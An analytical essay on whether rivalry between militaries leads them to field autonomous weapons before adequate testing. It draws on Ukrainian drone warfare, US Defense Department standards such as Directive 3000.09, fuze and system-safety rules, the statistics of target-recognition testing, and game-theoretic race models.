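# Whether military competition drives fielding of insufficiently reliable autonomy

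## What is the disagreement about, and what would count as evidence?

Modern weapons carry more and more software that steers them, recognises objects and, in a few cases, chooses what to attack. Before putting such a weapon into service, a military uses trials and analysis, known as test and evaluation, to judge whether it works and is safe. Some analysts argue that when a rival is building similar weapons, competition pushes armed forces to field autonomous weapons before they are safe. Others reply that armed forces keep unreliable weapons out of service because they want weapons they can rely on and control.

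The war between Russia and Ukraine shows the choice in a simple form. Both sides attack with FPV (first-person-view) drones, which are small, cheap machines that a pilot flies using the onboard camera and usually uses once, as a guided explosive. The pilot needs a radio link, which the enemy attacks by jamming, meaning radio interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation. Without the link, most drones "become scrap", according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

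One way around jamming is terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. The pilot marks a target while the video still works, and the software holds the lock after jamming breaks the connection. DroneXL, in *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), compared it to autofocus on a consumer camera and described it as fairly standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet. But in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away. So a unit that flies into jamming can either use immature guidance software or lose the drone.

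This is barely a dilemma for the unit, since the drone is lost anyway. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that one frontline unit had doubts about a module that takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, but ordered a first batch after a demonstration. A third option is a fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin cable back to its pilot and is unaffected by jamming. Euromaidan Press, in *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, called fibre-optic drones the best way to evade jamming entirely, but suggested that guidance software might be cheaper.

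### Who picks the target

Much of the debate borrows its vocabulary from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, in that vocabulary, is one that can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. There is also an operator-supervised kind, which lets a person step in and stop an attack. It still counts as autonomous, because it needs nobody's consent to begin one. (A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days; these are the definitions of the 2023 text.)

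Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends much more on who chooses the target than on how sophisticated the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon can track, identify, prioritise and home in on targets, provided a person selected them. The distinction can be thin for guided missiles. Some "fire and forget" missiles switch on their seeker only in mid-flight and then attack whatever it finds. The Department of Defense classes them as semi-autonomous so long as the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. That label would be hard to defend if a crew fired the same missile into a crowded strait without knowing what was there.

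Loitering munitions, which circle an area until they have a target to dive on, fall on both sides of the line. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) covers most of the examples below.

| Weapon | What the person does | What the software does | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | Selects the target and times the shot | Homes in on the target | Semi-autonomous |
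| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Flies the drone and marks the target | Holds the lock after jamming | Semi-autonomous |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions (US loitering munition) | Pilots it until the final dive | Pursues the selected target if the link fails | Semi-autonomous |
| Altius 600 and 700 (drones by the US company Anduril) | Reportedly approves each attack | Recognises and tracks targets, coordinates with other drones | Semi-autonomous in use, capable of more |
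| Harpy (Israeli, early 1990s) | Launches it | Detects and attacks radar emitters | Arguably autonomous |
| V2U (Russian, 2025) | Launches it | Reportedly selects and attacks targets | Autonomous, if the reports are right |

The Altius is hard to classify. It could reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but Anduril and its customers have set it up so that operators make the final decision. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its technical capacity. This makes evidence harder to find, because a military can buy the hardware and withhold only the autonomous mode. Under pressure, it could then allow that mode by changing a procedure, with no new purchase for an outsider to notice. The autonomy of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone is already disputed. After a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya, some analysts concluded that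 it had attacked autonomously, but the manufacturer rejects that description.

The phrase "specific target group" is also somewhat vague. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person still chose those targets.

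People also use the word "autonomous" far more loosely than the Pentagon does. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukraine has no legal definition and that Ukrainian sources often apply the term to any unmanned vehicle. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears to Be Making Its Way* examined two videos of supposedly automated FPV drones and found the claims a bit overblown, because an autopilot was keeping each drone on course after the link weakened or broke. Bondar and Mande use a much stricter standard. They write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and decides how to strike it, though they think the V2U comes closest. The much older Harpy does far less but may still meet the Pentagon's definition. The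 claims that autonomous weapons do not exist yet and that they have existed since the 1990s can therefore both be correct, under different definitions.

Most of the Ukrainian evidence concerns semi-autonomous weapons, such as drones that home in on a target chosen by a pilot. It can show whether an army at war will use immature software, but it is weak evidence about whether an army will let that software choose the targets.

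### Two ways for a weapon to fail

A weapon can fail to do its assigned task, as when a drone crashes in a field. Mission reliability is the probability that it does that task when used. A weapon can also attack people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, such as friendly troops or civilians. The Pentagon calls this unintended engagement.

The same software fault can make a weapon miss its target or kill people who were not the target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Russia lost the munition and the vehicle survived, but if an ambulance had been where the debris was, the same fault would have killed the people in it.

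The two failures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jamming cuts the link on 60 of 100 drone sorties and the other 40 hit their targets. Without guidance software, the 60 jammed drones crash harmlessly, so mission reliability is 40 percent and there are no unintended engagements. With mediocre guidance software, 24 of the 60 hit the right target, 33 hit nothing that matters, and 3 hit something the pilot never chose. Mission reliability rises to 64 percent, but unintended engagements rise from zero to three. Whether the software made the weapon more reliable depends on whether reliability means hitting more of the right targets or avoiding the wrong ones.

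The Department of Defense accepts this trade-off openly. It says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging a target. Any claim that armed forces insist on reliability therefore has to specify which failure they insist on avoiding, because an army could be strict about weapons that miss their targets and much laxer about weapons that hit bystanders.

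### The two positions

The first position is that rivalry produces a race to the bottom on safety, in which each competitor lowers its safety standard because it fears losing to the others. Paul Scharre (2021) gives a careful version of this argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He argues that militaries might manage the safety of AI systems more or less satisfactorily without competition, but the wish to field them before competitors do could make militaries accept more risk and cut corners on testing, especially in wartime. Scharre does not think that an AI arms race is under way. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In his argument, the perception of a race is enough to make militaries compromise on safety.

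The opposing position is that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unreliable autonomy, because commanders want weapons they can trust and effective control over their forces. Military institutions often specify equipment that is tougher than the commercial equivalent, even when this makes it heavier or harder to use. On this view, an unreliable autonomous weapon is a bad weapon, and a rival buying one is no reason to do the same. Scharre grants that these incentives exist and work against the race, so the two camps differ mainly over which pressure is stronger and under what conditions.

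### A test for premature fielding

Premature fielding means putting into service, because of a rival, a weapon that the same military would otherwise have held back as too unreliable or unsafe. A case has to meet four conditions:

1. The weapon fell short of the military's own standard, or of an alternative the military knew about.
2. The people who made the decision knew this, or could have known it.
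3. Fear of a rival caused the decision.
4. Without that fear, the military would have held the weapon back.

The first condition uses the military's own standard, because an outside critic can always find fault with a weapon. It also includes comparison with known alternatives, since a wartime unit may have no written standard for a device it has only just added. For the jammed drone, the obvious alternative is a fibre-optic cable. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both Russia and Ukraine had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to producing fibre-optic drones at scale. Both armies seem to have preferred the option that worked. But an alternative counts only if the unit could get it, and in mid-2025 Ukraine was still racing to catch up with Russian production.

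The weapon must also be in service. The Department of Defense defines fielding as operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. In Ukraine the two overlap. In May 2025, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 swarm drones a day against real targets, in "test configurations" of two to six.

The words "could have known" keep a military from escaping the charge by skipping tests. Actual knowledge alone would be too narrow a standard, because nobody has accident statistics for a new technology, and Scharre notes that institutions under pressure may distort their own perception of risk. Managers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

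The V-22 also shows why the evidence must separately establish cause. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a rival. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's acquisition chief later called "acquisition malpractice". Military buyers often rush programmes for domestic reasons. A case of haste therefore supports the race argument only if something ties it to a rival, such as a record of the decision that cites the rival's programme, or a test schedule that officials shortened just after news of the rival's progress. The rival need not actually be ahead, because a mistaken belief that it is can still lead officials to rush.

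Ukraine's drones are hard to classify as evidence for or against a race to the bottom. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers told CSIS that their path to autonomy was influenced by pressure from the enemy, the market, and foreign export controls, especially China's ban on selling Ukraine key drone components. A shortage of soldiers underlay the whole effort. Some of the enemy pressure is Russian jamming, which makes guidance software useful, but adopting that software is an ordinary countermeasure. Enemy pressure would amount to a race to the bottom only if Ukraine lowered its safety standards for fear of what Russia might field or gain.

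The fourth condition differs from the third when a decision has several causes, each sufficient by itself. For example, an army might fear its rival's drones but be so short of pilots that it would have fielded the same software anyway. Rivalry can also speed up a programme without making the weapon any worse, if it brings extra money that pays for extra testing. Meeting the fourth condition therefore requires showing that, without the rivalry, the military would have refused to field the weapon or waited. Direct evidence of this is rare, and the closest substitute is usually how the same military treated a similar weapon when no rival was pressing.

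Low reliability alone therefore proves little. Terminal guidance that misses half the time still improves mission reliability if the drone would otherwise be certain to crash. Armed forces also accept considerable danger regardless of what their rivals do. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents made up nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the force, a rate that Scharre calls "business as usual". The race argument requires evidence that standards fell below their usual level, and an unreliable weapon may show only that the usual level was low.

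Cancellation is equally ambiguous as evidence against the race argument. A military may drop an autonomous weapon because it cannot trust it, but also because the money ran out or a cheaper missile did the same job. It may also cancel because its rival became less of a threat, which would support the race argument, since the weapon was dropped after the pressure eased. Refusing one weapon under mild pressure also doesn't show what the same officers would do if they thought they were losing a war. Good evidence for restraint would be a military refusing a weapon that was ready to field, because it did not work well enough or might attack the wrong thing, while a rival was visibly ahead or catching up.

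## How do militaries decide that a weapon is reliable enough?

Judging whether a military lowered its safety standard for fear of a rival requires knowing what the standard was. The United States is the easiest country to check because it publishes many of its rules. Those rules treat a weapon that does not work and a weapon that harms the wrong people as separate problems, with separate tests. The strictest numerical requirements are for the safety of the soldiers who handle the weapon, while the rules on people near the target mostly set out a procedure and contain hardly any numbers.

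### Fuzes and the one-in-a-million limit

A fuze keeps a munition's warhead safe until launch and sets it off at the target. In between, the fuze has to arm, meaning that it releases the locks that stop the warhead from exploding. MIL-STD-1316, the American design standard for fuzes, limits how often a fuze may arm or go off too early. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing, lists the limits for launched munitions:

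| Phase | Arms too early | Goes off too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Inside the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From the tube to a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The well-known figure of one in a million for premature arming applies only before launch. After a shell leaves the tube, one fuze in a thousand may arm before the shell reaches a safe distance.

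Testing alone could never confirm a failure rate of one in a million, because it would use up millions of fuzes. Engineers calculate the rate instead. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could set off the warhead, and give each fault a pessimistic probability. Where two independent faults must happen together, they multiply the probabilities. Two locks that each fail once in a thousand times will both fail once in a million, provided no single cause, such as heat, can break both. Since the Second World War, fuze designers have therefore had to make arming depend on two independent physical conditions.

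Redington cites guidance from the Army's fuze safety board under which engineers put the failure probability of software at around 100 percent in this analysis, so the other locks have to meet the limit by themselves. That works for a fuze because a mechanical lock can sense whether a shell has left the gun. No mechanical lock can tell a tank from a bus, so the makers of a target recogniser cannot use this method. The closest equivalent to a second lock is having a person approve each target or using the weapon only in an area with no civilians.

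America's allies work in much the same way. NATO has its own fuze standard, STANAG 4187, and Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, told a fuze conference that American designers then had to meet both this standard and the American one. The revision Janow described added NATO's requirements to the American standard, along with an instruction to use a NATO guide when analysing any software that controls a fuze's safety features.

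Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, the edition before the current one, engineers calculate the failure rate only up to safe separation, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". The calculation doesn't cover the people near the target. It also leaves out whether the warhead explodes when it should, which engineers assess in a separate reliability analysis, so a fuze could meet every safety limit and still often fail to set off the warhead.

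There is no comparable general limit for hitting the target. Each weapons programme writes its own requirement, and nobody expects a missile to hit 999,999 times out of a million. The standard for fuzes is stricter because a fuze that goes off in the launcher can kill the crew, whereas a miss wastes a munition. Armed forces can hold to a very strict standard, but the strictest example concerns accidents to their own people, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a weapon that is safe for its crew and dangerous to bystanders.

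### Duds and the rule that gave way

Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets over an area, and some fail to explode. These duds lie on the ground like landmines until somebody clears them or steps on them. A more reliable cluster munition is also safer for civilians, so one might expect the requirements for reliability and civilian safety to support each other.

In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that by 2018 would require 99 percent of the bomblets in a cluster munition to explode, according to the Pentagon's announcement, *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008). Almost none of the military's existing cluster munitions met that standard, so the policy required the United States to take all but a tiny fraction of them out of active stocks by the end of 2018, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017).

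That did not happen, because in November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a new policy that kept the old munitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) explains that commanders could now use them in extreme situations to meet immediate needs in combat. In his memo, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*, Shanahan gave a reason that bears directly on the race argument: the United States must not lose its "competitive advantage against potential adversaries".

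This is fairly good evidence that rivalry can lead a military to relax a safety rule. Officials knew the weapons fell short of the Pentagon's own standard, and Shanahan, who signed the decision, cited adversaries. The 2008 policy shows what the military had otherwise planned to do. But the Pentagon was keeping an unreliable weapon already in service, not fielding a new one too early. Shanahan also wrote that the department would keep the munitions until it had more reliable replacements, so the lack of replacements might have led it to keep them even without a rival.

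### How the Pentagon rates a hazard

Fuzes and bomblets are narrow cases. The general American safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which covers hazards in any military system, including its software. Engineers list the ways in which the system could cause an accident. They rate each one by how bad the accident could be and how likely it is, and look up the combination in a table:

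| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. "Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A hazard that could kill somebody still counts as a Medium risk even when it is improbable, unless the designers eliminate it. Because "catastrophic" is the highest severity rating, a fault that could kill one person gets the same rating as a fault that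 could kill forty.

A programme can continue with a risk rated High, but the engineers must try to reduce that risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". They first try to design the hazard out, then add safety devices, then warnings, and as a last resort rely on procedures and training. The proper authority then has to accept whatever risk remains, and for Serious and High risks a representative of the users must formally agree. The standard defines acceptable risk as the risk that this authority is willing to accept.

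Because that definition is circular, a military under pressure from a rival could field a much more dangerous weapon without violating MIL-STD-882E. A senior official would only have to accept a risk that they would have refused without that pressure. The evidence would be in the signed risk acceptances, which outsiders rarely see.

Engineers cannot estimate software's failure rate from past experience as they do for a valve or a switch, so the Department of Defense instead sorts software into five categories by how much control it has. In the first, which the standard calls "autonomous", the software controls dangerous hardware and nobody can safely detect a fault and step in before the accident. In the second, an independent safeguard has time to intervene. In the third, a command needs somebody or something else to complete it, and there are backups. Software in the fourth category only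 supplies information that an operator uses, and software in the fifth has no effect on safety.

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to decide how much checking the software needs. Category-one software that could kill somebody gets the most checking, with analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. A programme can skip this work, but the engineers then record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal acceptance of the risk.

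"Autonomous" means something different in the safety standard than in Directive 3000.09. An FPV drone with terminal guidance is only semi-autonomous under the directive, but its guidance software arguably still belongs in category one of the standard, because once jamming has cut off the pilot, nobody can correct the drone if it swerves towards something else.

Until recently the standard contained little specifically about civilians in a war zone. Its definition of an accident included anyone's unintentional death, but its foreword referred to protecting "personnel". *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a revision of 27 September 2023 that added civilian harm. Programmes must now identify requirements for reducing that harm. The Pentagon plan behind the revision suggested features such as a way to abort an attack after launch.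 The changes Hales lists do not include a numerical limit on civilian deaths.

### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 adds rules for weapons that steer themselves or choose targets.

The first requirement is that developers check the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. This applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. If the software changes, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

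The second is a limit on time and area. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and place its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was new in 2023. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without bounds. In the fuze designers' terms, the limit is a second lock, because a civilian can die only if the software makes a mistake and the civilian is inside the permitted area.

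Third, developers must make the weapon robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive gives no number for this, but it has the Pentagon's research chief oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be. Scharre also noticed that the wording on testing and training had become weaker. In 2012 they had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended, and in 2023 they had only to "provide sufficient confidence" that it did.

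Autonomous weapons then face a senior review. Before formal development, the Pentagon's policy and research chiefs and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check, among other things, that the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". Before fielding, the acquisition chief replaces the research chief on the panel, which checks the test results, the operators' training and a legal review. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

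Quite a lot escapes this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, again by attacking only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

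The 2023 text widened these exemptions. Under the old text, Scharre explains, people had to be present with a supervised defensive weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The Navy can now put such a weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Scharre does not link this change to any rival, so the change alone doesn't show that military competition loosened the rule.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and somebody would most likely ask for a waiver during a war with a major rival. The directive's separate section on testing would still apply, but nobody would have to show those three officials that the testing had happened.

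It is hard to say how much the review has restrained anyone. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new text had made a vague process clear without adding major new limits on development. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that officials have declined to discuss individual weapons since the 2023 update. The review may have discouraged officers from proposing risky weapons. But it had blocked none by March 2019, so its existence is weak evidence that the American military holds unreliable autonomy back.

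### Why a test on tanks is not enough

The directive's insistence on realistic surroundings can look like bureaucratic caution, but it has a simple mathematical basis. Automatic target recognition is software that classifies objects in sensor data as targets or non-targets. Suppose that a recogniser detects 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks, and that the weapon attacks everything the recogniser labels a tank. Now send it to two places, each with ten tanks:

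| | Busy town | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 10 | 10 |
| Other vehicles present | 1,000 (civilian) | 20 |
| Tanks attacked, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Other vehicles attacked, on average | 10 | 0.2 |
| Share of attacks that hit tanks | 49% | 98% |

With the same software, almost every attack in open country is correct, but in the town the weapon attacks slightly more civilian vehicles than tanks. This happens because the 1 percent error rate applies to a thousand vehicles in the town.

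If testers put only tanks on the range, they would measure the 95 percent detection rate but not the 1 percent rate of mistaking other vehicles for tanks, and they would get the same result for both places. A recogniser that labelled every object a tank would get a perfect score. To predict wrong attacks, testers need the error rate on vehicles that are not targets and the number of such vehicles that will be around when somebody uses the weapon. A change of surroundings can therefore justify a new review even if the software is the same.

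### How many trials it takes

Measuring a low error rate takes far more trials than people tend to expect. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials on civilian vehicles is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need that chance to fall to 5 percent, which for small *p* takes about 3/*p* trials, all without an error.

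So testers need about 300 error-free trials to support an error rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent. If one error occurs, the first figure rises to roughly 470. Suppose a commander wanted to limit the weapon in the town to attacking a civilian vehicle on one mission in ten, on average. With a thousand vehicles present, the error rate would have to be 0.01 percent, which would take 30,000 error-free trials to support. A limit of one in a million, like the one for fuzes before launch, would take three million.

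The trials also have to be independent and realistic. Three hundred video frames of the same truck from the same angle provide little more evidence than one trial, and results for trucks in a desert are a poor guide to how the system will recognise buses in the rain. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developers change the software, because the earlier trials tested a different recogniser. The Department of Defense tells testers to use automated tools and simulation for this wherever feasible. Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but the reliability of the results depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

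Testing whether the weapon finds tanks takes far fewer trials than testing whether it is safe for bystanders, which even thousands of trials may not establish. If the weapon recognises 95 out of 100 tanks, the true rate is probably between 89 and 98 percent, which is precise enough for a commander to judge whether it is useful. Programme managers in a hurry would therefore be tempted to cut the bystander testing.

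The cut in testing would also be hard to notice. If a weapon wrongly attacked 1 percent of civilian vehicles, a test on 20 of them would show no errors about 82 percent of the time. The programme could then truthfully report that its weapon had never attacked a civilian vehicle in testing. The number of non-targets in the test is therefore a more useful guide to whether competition has lowered a safety standard than whether the weapon passed.

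### Fewer wrong attacks, more misses

A recogniser usually gives each object a score for how much it resembles a target, and the weapon attacks if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the weapon more cautious. It attacks fewer civilian vehicles, but it also lets more tanks go, because some real tanks are half hidden or badly lit and get low scores. Here is the same recogniser at three settings. The figures for the two higher settings are invented:

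| Threshold | Tanks detected | Other vehicles mistaken for tanks | Attacked in the town | Attacked in open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 9.5 tanks, 10 civilian vehicles | 9.5 tanks, 0.2 others |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 8 tanks, 1 civilian vehicle | 8 tanks, 0.02 others |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 5 tanks, 0.1 civilian vehicles | 5 tanks, 0.002 others |

Moving from the low to the middle setting lets one and a half more tanks escape in both the town and open country, but it spares nine civilian vehicles in the town and only about a fifth of one in open country. A sensible commander might therefore choose different settings for the two places. The missed tanks can go on to kill the commander's own soldiers.

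Fuze designers face an older version of this conflict between safety and reliability. If a fuze has two locks and each releases correctly 99 percent of the time, the fuze arms on about 98 percent of shots. A third lock would make the crew safer but produce more duds.

Better software could reduce both kinds of error at once, but developing it takes time and data. A military could lower the firing threshold without either, and would have an obvious reason to do so if it were losing tank battles. The Department of Defense directive requires a new senior review only for changes that go substantially beyond what the officials approved, and it does not specify whether lowering the threshold would count as such a change.

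## Why would competition make a military accept a less safe weapon?

Two armies that would both rather test their weapons properly can still rush them into service if each fears that the other will field its weapons first. This is a version of the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as the problem that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

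### The fear of being the only one to wait

Jervis compared the dilemma to two games. In the stag hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well, but anyone who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. With weapons testing in place of hunting, an army would rank the possible outcomes like this, from best (1) to worst (4):

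| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both armies test fully | 1 | 2 |
| It rushes while the rival tests | 2 | 1 |
| Both rush | 3 | 3 |
| It tests while the rival rushes | 4 | 4 |

In a stag hunt, both armies most prefer that both test their weapons fully, so they need only enough trust in each other to do it. Trust doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each army does better by rushing whatever the other does. But Jervis notes that cooperation becomes possible if the players expect to meet repeatedly.

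In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to keep testing while its rival fields the weapon. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited in this way drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state with a wide margin of safety can safely wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed their country had such a margin, even if Russia got ahead. The programme's supporters thought a Russian lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

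Planners can also talk themselves into a race by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and it concluded that Britain should build.

Trust is harder to build when neither side can check what the other is doing. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite a Cold War treaty that banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test exists for AI that would reveal a harmful system before it does harm. An army willing to test for another year therefore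 has little way to confirm that its rival is doing the same.

### Why testing is what suffers

The security dilemma by itself explains why both sides arm, but not why they would field weapons that haven't been thoroughly tested. Testing takes time, and for AI it may take a great deal. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre cites a 2017 report in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, called deep neural networks immature in their reliability and doubted that existing methods could validate them. A RAND study two years later found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". An army gains very little by skipping a three-week test, but waiting for a test that nobody yet knows how to do properly could take years, so the temptation to go ahead without it is much greater.

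Scharre argues that military bureaucracies can be slow and still rush, even within the same programme. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first flight, yet took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment.

Scharre uses a definition of an arms race that requires military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year, compared with the normal 4 or 5 percent. But he argues that competition can lead officials to accept less safe weapons even if they only believe they are in a race. A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs went further, calling the perception of a race a greater danger to each country than falling behind.

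More recently, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition". He expects both to have roughly the same AI. He argued that a lead of six to twelve months between their companies means little to an American military that is at least five years behind the companies in using the technology. In his view, success depends on working out how to use it well. This somewhat weakens the argument that competition causes a race to the bottom, because an army gains little by being first with a system it doesn't yet know how to use. The danger remains, though, since officials could still mistake early fielding for successful adoption.

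Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig makes a different argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but denies that superiority is the same as security. Superior weapons deter attacks but don't prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy new technology soon after it appears, and Danzig expects their safety standards to be lower and less well funded than America's. An American lead could thus increase the risk of accidents even if the Pentagon never relaxed its own testing, because the next country to field the weapon might be less careful. He also thinks that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. An official who has to weigh a rival's visible progress against a risk with no number attached will probably give more weight to the rival's progress.

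### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this kind of reasoning into a small mathematical model. They designed it for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they thought it could apply to other races in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. It has four ingredients:

- **Capability** (*c*) is how good a team is at building the technology.
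- **Safety** (*s*) is how many precautions the team chooses to take, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- **Enmity** (*e*) is how much a team minds its rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.
- **The probability of disaster** is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the safety level of the winning team.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so any safety a team adds lowers its score by the same amount. A team gets 1 if it wins and its project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster.

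Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its project would succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard has no reason to overtake when

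*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without being overtaken, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it tried 0.6 instead, the laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of nearly 0.4, when staying behind would bring only 0.3. At 0.4, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by racing. Here is the probability of disaster for other values:

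| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The same team wins in every cell of the table. Without a rival, it would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is lost speed. The trailing team never fields anything, but it makes a disaster likely by being close enough to threaten the leader.

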